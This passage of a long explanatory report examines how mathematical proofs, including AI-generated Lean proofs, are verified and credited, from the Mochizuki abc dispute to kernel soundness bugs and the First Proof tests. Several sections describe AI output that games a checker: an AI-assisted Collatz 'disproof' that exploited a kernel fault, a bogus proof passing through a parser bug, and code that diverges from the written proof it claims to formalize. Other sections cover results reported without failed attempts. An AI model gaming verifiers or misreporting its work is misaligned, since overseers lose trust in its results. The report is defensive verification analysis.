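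Joshi thinks both sides are wrong. Mochizuki's proof depends on comparing and averaging over many different versions of the same arithmetic. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) argues that Mochizuki asserted without proof that these versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to argue that they can't. Joshi says he has constructed them using perfectoid fields, which Scholze introduced, and that his papers and Mochizuki's together prove the conjecture. If he is right, this would explain why the critics found something missing and why Mochizuki was sure it was there. It would also put the argument in terms more number theorists know.

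Neither side has accepted Joshi's work. New Scientist's *Bitter divisions over controversial maths proof* (2024) reported that Mochizuki and his supporters were unconvinced, and in 2025 Mochizuki compared a series of preprints, evidently Joshi's, to the "hallucinations" of ChatGPT. Scholze and Stix would have to give up their argument that the different versions can't exist. Most of the people best placed to check Joshi's papers belong to one of the two camps, and both camps have already made up their minds.

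### Trying to settle it in Lean

In March 2026 ZEN University, an online university in Japan, revealed that a team called Project LANA had been checking IUT with the proof assistant Lean since autumn 2023. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members under Fumiharu Kato, and it would be hard to put together a team with a better chance of being heard by both camps. Two of them, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which answered Scholze's challenge to formalize a difficult theorem of his. Hoshi had taken part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side. Kedlaya, who had kept in touch with experts on IUT, had come to think that the apparent inconsistency was due to "a miscommunication".

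Hoshi's task was to explain the theory to the others, especially how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In the statements that ZEN Mathematics Center published, he wrote that many members still felt, after more than a year, that there was "some insurmountable wall there". Topaz said that the team could describe the sticking point precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it.

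The interim report of July 2026 suspended judgment on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture. As ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises it, Mochizuki's papers don't clearly explain why two ways of calculating a certain volume are "tautologically equivalent". They also don't explain how one of several possible outputs of the algorithm is identified with the data determined by its input.

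Readers disagreed about what this meant for the 2018 manuscript. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician who has followed the dispute on his blog, concluded in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was one. A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, replied with passages from the LANA report in which the team agrees that the Scholze–Stix loop doesn't close and that repairing it would make the inequality useless. But the team thinks Mochizuki's intended argument makes its comparison on one side of the link and never goes around that loop. The argument depends instead on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but that the team can't prove.

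These readings conflict less than they seem to. Scholze and Stix seem to have been right about which step of the proof has a gap, but their explanation of why the proof must fail may not apply to the argument Mochizuki intended. Woit is right that the published papers contain a gap, since a team that included one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues discussed the theory for more than a year and many of its members still could not follow that step. Mochizuki is responsible for supplying the missing argument.

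Mochizuki has his own Lean project, which Hoshi works on too. Mochizuki divides it into five stages, beginning with the disputed step and working back towards the foundations. He sees Lean mainly as a way of communicating an argument whose logic he considers simple. In April 2026 he had only "skeletal" code for the end of the first stage, and he had not released it. The code starts from a "Theorem 3.11.5" that is not in the original papers. He made it by moving part of the corollary's proof into the theorem. If Lean accepts this code, that will show only that the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11.5, whose own proof may now need the missing argument.

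The length of the theory is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model Claude formalized the theorem in eleven days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. But specialists already understood that proof, whereas LANA doesn't yet have a complete argument to translate.

James Douglas Boyd, who published a long article on the dispute in 2025, doubts that Lean can settle it. Whoever writes the code has to decide whether to keep the copies distinct or treat them as the same object, which is what the parties disagree about. Each side could write a version that supports its own view and then reject the other side's version as unfaithful.

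Boyd's objection is much stronger against a failed formalization than against a successful one. If Mochizuki's group produced a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture, nobody would have to agree with them about labels, because the conjecture is a short statement about whole numbers that everyone understands. But if a formalization got stuck, Mochizuki could say that the programmers had misunderstood him. Lean could therefore prove him right, but it probably can't prove him wrong unless he first agrees on what it should check.

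### The announcement of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed proofs of the abc conjecture and many other statements in number theory. He said he had found them with one colleague, working "heavily heavily" with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that he had released only the statements. 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, counted 41 Lean files, which contain definitions and theorems but only a placeholder for each proof. Alpöge said the rest would "be out soon".

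As of 8 December, a proof of the abc conjecture had been announced, but no outsider could check it. There were good reasons to expect a real proof. Less than three weeks earlier, Alpöge had released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit distance proof, said he expected proofs of the new results shortly. But his expectation rested on Alpöge's record, because there was not yet an argument to read.

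The statement files are still useful because they specify in advance what a proof must establish and make the claim easier to refute. No single triple can refute the ordinary abc conjecture, because a defender can always choose a larger $K_\varepsilon$. Alpöge's version gives an explicit formula for the constant, so one triple that broke the bound would refute it.

Announcing before publishing has drawbacks, though. Mochizuki often quotes a rule from the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, that mathematicians should announce a theorem only when they believe they can provide full details "in a timely manner". Otherwise they may block other people's research. A few weeks' delay would do little harm, but a delay of years would leave other number theorists unsure whether the problem was still worth working on. The tech writer Aakash Gupta compared the release to Robert Hooke's publication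 of his law of springs as an anagram in 1676, which let Hooke claim the discovery without revealing it until two years later.

If the proofs appear and Lean accepts them, the abc conjecture will be a theorem, but that would not show that Mochizuki proved it in 2012. An argument can have a gap even when its conclusion is true, as Wiles's 1993 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem did. A new proof would bear on IUT only if it contradicted one of Mochizuki's inequalities or provided the comparison that LANA couldn't find. Otherwise the question about Corollary 3.12 would stay open, and fewer people would probably be willing to work on it, since most people who cared about IUT did so because of abc.

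### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Something similar happened in the early twentieth century to a group of Italian geometers led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi. They worked out much of the theory of algebraic surfaces, relying heavily on geometric intuition. Around 1905 Enriques and Severi each published a proof of an important theorem about how families of curves can move on a surface. Henri Poincaré proved it using analysis in 1910, so the theorem itself was not in doubt when Severi pointed out a flaw in Enriques's proof in 1921. The two men quarrelled about the flaw for years, and Enriques died in 1946 without repairing the proof. A satisfactory algebraic proof came only in the 1960s, using tools that neither man had.

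Other results of the school were false. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface pinches like the tip of a double cone. Half a century later Wolf Barth found one with 65. By about 1950, outsiders had trouble telling which of the school's theorems they could rely on, because the Italians used words such as "generic" without exact definitions. A critic often couldn't say precisely what a proof had left out, and there was no single disputed corollary to argue over.

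Bartel van der Waerden, Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry using modern algebra, and over the following decades mathematicians re-proved the results they needed from the Italian school. Many of these, including the classification of surfaces, turned out to be right, but nobody ever gave a verdict on the school's work as a whole. Mathematicians did the rebuilding because they wanted to use the theorems. Hardly anyone outside Mochizuki's circle needs IUT for anything except abc, so there has been much less reason to rebuild it.

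### Why consensus fails

The most obvious condition for a breakdown is that checking the proof takes more work than mathematicians can do without harming their careers. A reader of IUT has to get through the four papers and, by Mochizuki's own list, two decades of earlier results. A young mathematician who spends three years on this and reports a gap has little to publish, and one who reports that the proof is right enters a dispute. Kedlaya, who is well established, says that if LANA reaches a positive conclusion he is prepared to "expend social capital" on it, which few junior people could risk doing. The work involved doesn't cause a breakdown by itself, though. The Kepler proof exhausted its referees too, but Hales found another way to have it checked.

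The lack of a restatement that both sides accept matters more. Perelman's terse papers had three such restatements within a few years, and specialists could compare them. Scholze and Stix restated IUT, as did Joshi, but Mochizuki rejected both versions as different theories. As long as only the author can say whether a restatement is faithful, nobody can check the proof independently of him. The Italian geometers had a milder form of this problem, because much of their reasoning depended on intuition that outsiders didn't share.

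The parties also need to agree on which step is decisive, as Katz and Wiles did in 1993. Everyone in the abc dispute focuses on the same corollary, but they disagree about what would show that it fails. LANA's compatibility condition might serve as the decisive step if Mochizuki accepted that his proof depends on it and said what would count as proving it.

A dispute becomes harder to end when an institution with an interest in the outcome accepts the proof. The referees at Mochizuki's journal may have done careful work, but outsiders can't tell, and the decision gave his supporters an official verdict to cite without persuading his critics. A decision by a journal with no connection to RIMS would have had more influence, whether it accepted or rejected the proof.

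Finally, experts leave without giving a verdict. Woit used to consult specialists before writing about IUT, but he stopped, largely because they told him it was a waste of time and they weren't going to engage with it any more. Each specialist's decision is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether a silent expert has found a mistake, given up halfway or never opened the papers. Mochizuki can count the few who stayed and endorse the proof, while his critics can treat everyone else's silence as agreement.

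## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no expert is willing to read. Lean didn't help in the abc dispute, because nobody had a complete argument to put into it. Since September 2026, AI companies have released complete proofs that run to millions of lines, and the main reason to believe them is that Lean accepts them.

A Lean file contains statements and proofs. The author, human or AI, writes a proof using commands that do much of the work automatically, and Lean expands it into a raw proof made of very small steps. A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel should reject any bad step, so someone who trusts it doesn't need to trust the commands or the author.

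In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, argues that Lean code is good evidence for a proof once someone has checked four things. The formal statement must match the informal one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and it must not exploit a fault in Lean's kernel. Buzzard was writing a month after OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of which came with some Lean code. His view falls between assuming that the papers with Lean code had to be correct and dismissing the code because Lean had recently had a serious bug and an AI model might exploit the next one. Nobody had yet done all four checks on many of the October papers, although he had no reason to think that any would fail.

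### Checking the statement

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it is the statement that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$,

$$n\ge 3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

A mathematician who starts the natural numbers at 1 would read this as the theorem. Lean starts them at 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. The file still compiles because it contains no proof, and Lean doesn't check whether an unproved statement is true.

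Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake immediately. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author had excluded zero but written "for some $n\ge3$" instead of "for every $n\ge3$". For given values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the equation $a^n+b^n=c^n$ holds for at most one $n$, because a solution needs $c$ to be larger than $a$ and $b$, and then $(a/c)^n+(b/c)^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows and can equal 1 only once. The altered statement is therefore easy to prove. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

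Anyone who knows Lean would spot the zero quickly. Other statements take much longer to read because they use concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of expert-reviewed definitions and theorems. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, still needed more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of its code are definitions that affect what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the exceptional groups.

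He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group was mistakenly left off the list, since an omission would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the definition doesn't let in too many groups, since such a definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that this code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive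 too, but someone who saw only that the paper came with working Lean code would think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

### Compiling 13 million lines

When a project is compiled, Lean checks every file and stops if it finds an error. A laptop can compile a small project after a short wait, but Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, needed a more powerful computer than Buzzard had.

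Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. He was an obvious choice because he had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a proof of the theorem himself. According to Anthropic, Claude's version contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code compiled there but took nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib.

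An outside check of Anthropic's proof ran on a machine that Anthropic provided. A dishonest company could in principle rig such a machine, but the code is public, so anyone with similar hardware could expose the fraud by repeating the run.

Buzzard says that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formalization, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and the code follows the literature of the 1990s. He was impressed, however, that an AI system could turn thousands of pages of published mathematics into Lean in eleven days. He expects the same methods to expose weak points in newer work, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

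### Matching the proof to the statement

Even Lean code that compiles may not prove what its author says it proves. Somewhere in millions of lines, the author might have redefined a symbol so that a theorem with a famous name became trivial. The author might also have added the hard part as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

A program called comparator checks for both problems. Someone writes a short *challenge file*, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with a placeholder where the proof should be. Comparator then tests whether the theorem in the large project is the same one, including the definitions behind it, and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms. The reader can then read only the challenge file. Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat proof, and it passed.

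The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for any proof that might be "malicious". It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category, whatever the intentions of the people who release them. A pair of blue check marks beside a theorem, the ordinary sign of success in Lean, is not enough for such proofs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows the marks beside a bogus proof short enough to fit in one screenshot. The proof exploited a fault in how Lean cut up pieces of text, which was unrelated to the kernel.

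### Faults in the kernel

A fault in the kernel is worse, because everything else depends on it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The kernel accepted Kumar's file, but the file proved nothing about the conjecture.

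Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). To handle certain complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that. This step could drop some of the original inputs, so the kernel never checked them. By putting nonsense in one of those inputs, a user could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

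Lean users could also check proofs with nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda too. Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel missed, but an unrelated bug let through exactly the kind of nonsense that Kumar's file contained. Another user had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

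Two checkers are unlikely to miss the same error by chance, provided they don't share a blind spot, but a model that searches both for weaknesses can look for errors that both would miss. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, goes further in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he compares carrying proofs around for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

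Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence on the other side. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity model to find several more faults in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other criticism holds up better. Lean's kernel has built-in complicated definitions that some other systems derive from a few basic axioms, so more can go wrong in it.

AI models have shown little sign so far of cheating in this way unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But models had become very good at finding such bugs, and he wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

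The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Its correctness proof interprets everything con-leche accepts as a statement about sets. If con-leche ever accepted a contradiction, set theory would contain one too, which would be a problem for most of mathematics and not just for Lean. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) points out that bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure.

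This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A fault in the kernel could undermine that proof only if the proof happened to depend on the fault. That is much less likely than a fault affecting at least one of all the proofs that anyone might submit.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for $s>1$ is the sum

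$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. Where this function equals zero determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros at $-2,-4,-6$ and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part exactly ½.

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists had reviewed before Alpöge's release. It says that for every complex $s$, if $\zeta(s)=0$, $s$ is not a negative even number and $s\ne1$, then the real part of $s$ is ½. The condition $s\ne1$ is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function is normally undefined. Mathlib's construction happens to give $\zeta(1)\approx-0.977$. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that an earlier version of the statement left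 the condition out, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Alpöge's release also proves four related theorems, and a reader can check what all five mean by reading about twenty lines.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the rest on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks and their results, the most important of which are these:

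| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or unfinished code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the theorems | An assumption posing as a proof | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorems with a separate challenge file | An altered definition | All five match |
| Run every file through the kernel again | Code that had bypassed the kernel | All accepted |
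| Check the raw proof with nanoda | A fault in the official kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Check the raw proof with con-leche | A programming mistake in a checker, or a flaw in Lean's logic | Accepted in about 3 minutes |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its time limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit.

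The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and two separate tools had compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. The external checkers worked on an exported copy of the raw proof, which contains no executable code. This mattered because the project used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions that could display check marks beside Ilunga's bogus proof.

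Claude had written both the proof and con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If these had been the only checks, the case would have depended heavily on one company's model. But nanoda and several other checkers also accepted the proof, and people at other institutions ran their own checks. Rubinstein ran one on the University of Waterloo's servers, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also used Claude Code, but anyone can inspect and rerun his scripts.

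Checking the exported proof also took fewer computing resources. Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for it, a tenth of what Anthropic's machine had for the Fermat proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of only 76,000 lines. All six checkers in Lean's strictest test accepted it, including the current versions of con-leche and con-ron. Larger projects may still be hard to check. De Moura mentions one of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he wrote in October that the existing way of running external checkers would not scale to such projects.

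### A correct theorem with an unchecked text

The Riemann proof had no paper, so there was no text to compare with the code. For its Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, OpenAI published both a long paper and Lean code, and described the code as a formalization of the paper's results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that a smooth flow with an outside force acting on it can break down in finite time.

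Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the two proofs differ. They start with a much simpler example. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$. The claim to prove is that $p(x)\ge0$ whenever $x\ge-1$. They wrote a bad proof that factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked ChatGPT to turn it into Lean. This factorisation is wrong, because at $x=0$ the product is $-1$, whereas $p(0)=1$. ChatGPT's Lean code used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the written proof would have concluded that the written proof was right.

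When an AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, the code can end up departing from the written proof it is meant to formalize. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nobody checks whether it follows the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can get its code accepted only by departing from it.

In OpenAI's case, one mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns undoing a certain kind of differentiation, an operation written $N^{-1}$. The paper bounds the result and its first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the original function $F$. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$:

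$$\text{paper: }\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: }\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Both arguments break the function into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper, the wave of frequency $k$ contributes about $1/|k|^3$. In two dimensions the total is finite for any power above 2, so 3 is the smallest whole power that works. The Lean code uses the fourth power, which requires the function to have one more derivative, so its result is weaker than the paper's.

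The second mismatch is larger. At one point the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using a single measure of the difference between two flows. The bound in the Lean code also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies in space, and the code proves this bound differently, without a theorem that the paper cites. The code that Bastounis and colleagues examined has no counterpart to the paper's bound or to the paper's argument for it.

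They argue that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, so the paper needs referees like any other. They don't claim that it is wrong. Their argument is persuasive, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture likewise established the theorem without certifying the original text. Their evidence gives little reason to doubt OpenAI's theorem. The Lean proof takes its own route, which has to be valid, and an estimate that needs one more derivative is good enough if the functions are smooth. The people most at risk are mathematicians who want to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work and assume that Lean has checked it.

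The same authors prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no computer program can solve in general. That result concerns the worst possible texts, and little follows from it about a typical paper. In practice, AI can help with the comparison. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the two passages, it took about three minutes on each, but confirming its findings by hand was slow.

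### What a certificate can't provide

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis came a day after the proof, but understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) outlines the argument. Number theory gives an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes, analysis uses this limit to rule out zeros to the right of the line where the real part is ½, and a known symmetry of the zeta function deals with the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still reduced that stage to thirteen assumptions it did not prove.

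On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several readers had reported problems that AI models helped them find. Still, mathematicians could read Masullo's draft and argue about it. They can rely on Alpöge's theorem immediately, but must extract the ideas from his code before applying them to other problems. Buzzard's Fermat project is continuing for much the same reason. He promised his funders a document that would let people explore the modern proof, whereas Claude formalized an older one.

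A computer-checked proof also does little to settle who deserves credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a "time-stamp", a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it. A dated file shows that someone had a proof by a certain day, but not whose ideas the proof used, the question Buckmaster and OpenAI later disputed.

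A Lean certificate also doesn't show how much of the work a model did. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. These are very different achievements for an AI system. A second run can provide some evidence of this. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 AI agents reproduced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which makes it less likely that the first success was a fluke. But Anthropic ran that experiment too, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the agents did along the way.

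## Settling who did the work

Suppose a company publishes a correct proof and says that its model found the proof alone. The model may have worked only from the problem statement, or a mathematician may have given it the decisive idea. It may also have failed on 500 other problems first, or taken most of the argument from an old paper. The proof could be word for word the same in every case, so a claim about how it was produced needs evidence beyond the proof itself.

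### What outsiders need to know

Outsiders need to see the prompts, including anything the model carried over from earlier conversations. Mossel points out that many chatbots keep summaries of past chats, so the transcript of one chat may omit the hint that mattered. Outsiders also need to know what people did between prompts. A mathematician who reads ten failed attempts and tells the model to go back to the third has contributed something, even if the message contains no mathematics.

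The number of attempts matters because companies tend to announce only their successes. A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries has about a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of solving it at least once in fifty. Anyone who sees only the successful attempt can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The computing cost also matters, because few mathematicians can use a method that costs millions of dollars per theorem.

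Experts also need to know what was in the model's training data, which, unlike the published literature, only the developer can search. Mossel describes how an old proof can look new without anyone lying. The user reads in the model's output that a search found no earlier solution, and takes this as a sign that the result is original. Mossel wants developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript. Almost no current claim from a commercial developer would count as valid by that standard, but most disputes can be settled with less. A transcript can show whether a mathematician supplied the key idea even if the training data stays secret.

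By August 2026 Anthropic had released a fairly full record of an earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous best of 41.6%. An employee who is not a mathematician had told Claude to try to prove the whole hypothesis, and after that mostly sent encouragement. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). The copies downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Anthropic published detailed transcripts, so readers can judge how much help Claude had, but they can't tell how many other famous problems Anthropic's staff had given Claude without success.

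### The Olympiad medals of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students attempt six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

The companies described similar conditions. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet access or calculator. The main difference was the grading. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its answers, while Google DeepMind gave its answers to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who also mark the students' work. The coordinators' marking made Google DeepMind's score better evidence at the time, although OpenAI published its proofs so that others could mark them. OpenAI also announced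 its score even though the organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July.

Neither set of graders could say how the models had produced the answers. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. A student would have had to memorise this material.

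### First Proof

By early 2026, employees of AI companies were writing most of the papers about AI and mathematics. Daniel Spielman, a mathematician at Yale, said the result "comes across as a bit of an advertisement", as Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported. He and ten other mathematicians responded with a test called First Proof. On 5 February they published ten questions from their own research that they had never put online. They had already answered the questions in proofs of about five pages. They posted the answers encrypted, so that entrants couldn't read them early and the organisers couldn't change them later, and released them on 13 February.

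Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues say in *First Proof* (2026) that they took no funding for the project and that none of them worked for an AI company. Anyone could enter, and the organisers asked for complete transcripts. Their rules barred the AI from relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help in finding the core of the problem.

Some of the answers were less secret than the organisers had thought. A sketch of the first proof had been on its author's website, a proof nearly identical to the ninth already existed, and the main idea of the best AI answer to the tenth was in an earlier paper. Specialists missed this material when writing about their own research, so a company that announces hundreds of results across mathematics should expect to miss more.

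The best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests. OpenAI posted its answers at midnight, about a minute after the official ones came out, so it can't have copied them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its answers had a high chance of being correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five, because the company had come to believe that its answer to the second problem was wrong after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

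In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They had also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, and for some problems they had picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, so different versions solved different problems. Suggesting a strategy seems to break the rule against human ideas, though asking for more detail might not. Outsiders can't judge how much the suggestions mattered, because OpenAI didn't publish its exchanges with the model, only examples meant to "simulate" them.

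Google DeepMind kept a much better record. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged, did not alter the answers and published the raw prompts and outputs. They emailed their answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, as one organiser later confirmed. The company counted six correct answers, though only five of the seven experts it consulted accepted its answer to the eighth problem. However, the paper acknowledges that people chose the better of two runs for each problem.

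Together, the two companies seemed to have solved eight problems, while everyone using public models had solved three. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the gap. The companies might have had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. The organisers couldn't tell which, so they decided to run the next tests themselves.

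In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) accepted only systems built on publicly available models. They started each system on a fresh rented computer, gave it the ten problems and up to 24 hours, and allowed no further contact. About 30 specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these terms. The best system in June and October was ProofCouncil, which academics built to have models from several companies check one another's work.

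| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Against the rules, but nobody checked | None | None |
| Who judged the answers | Informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
| Best score | 6 (Google DeepMind) | 7 (ProofCouncil, $3,186) | 9 (ProofCouncil, $1,888) |
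| OpenAI's score | 5 (unreleased model) | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $117) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra, $36) |

Because some of the June answers were borderline, Howlett gives ProofCouncil a score of six or seven and ChatGPT four or five. The October figures come from First Proof (2026), which also reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. A system based on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, solved none.

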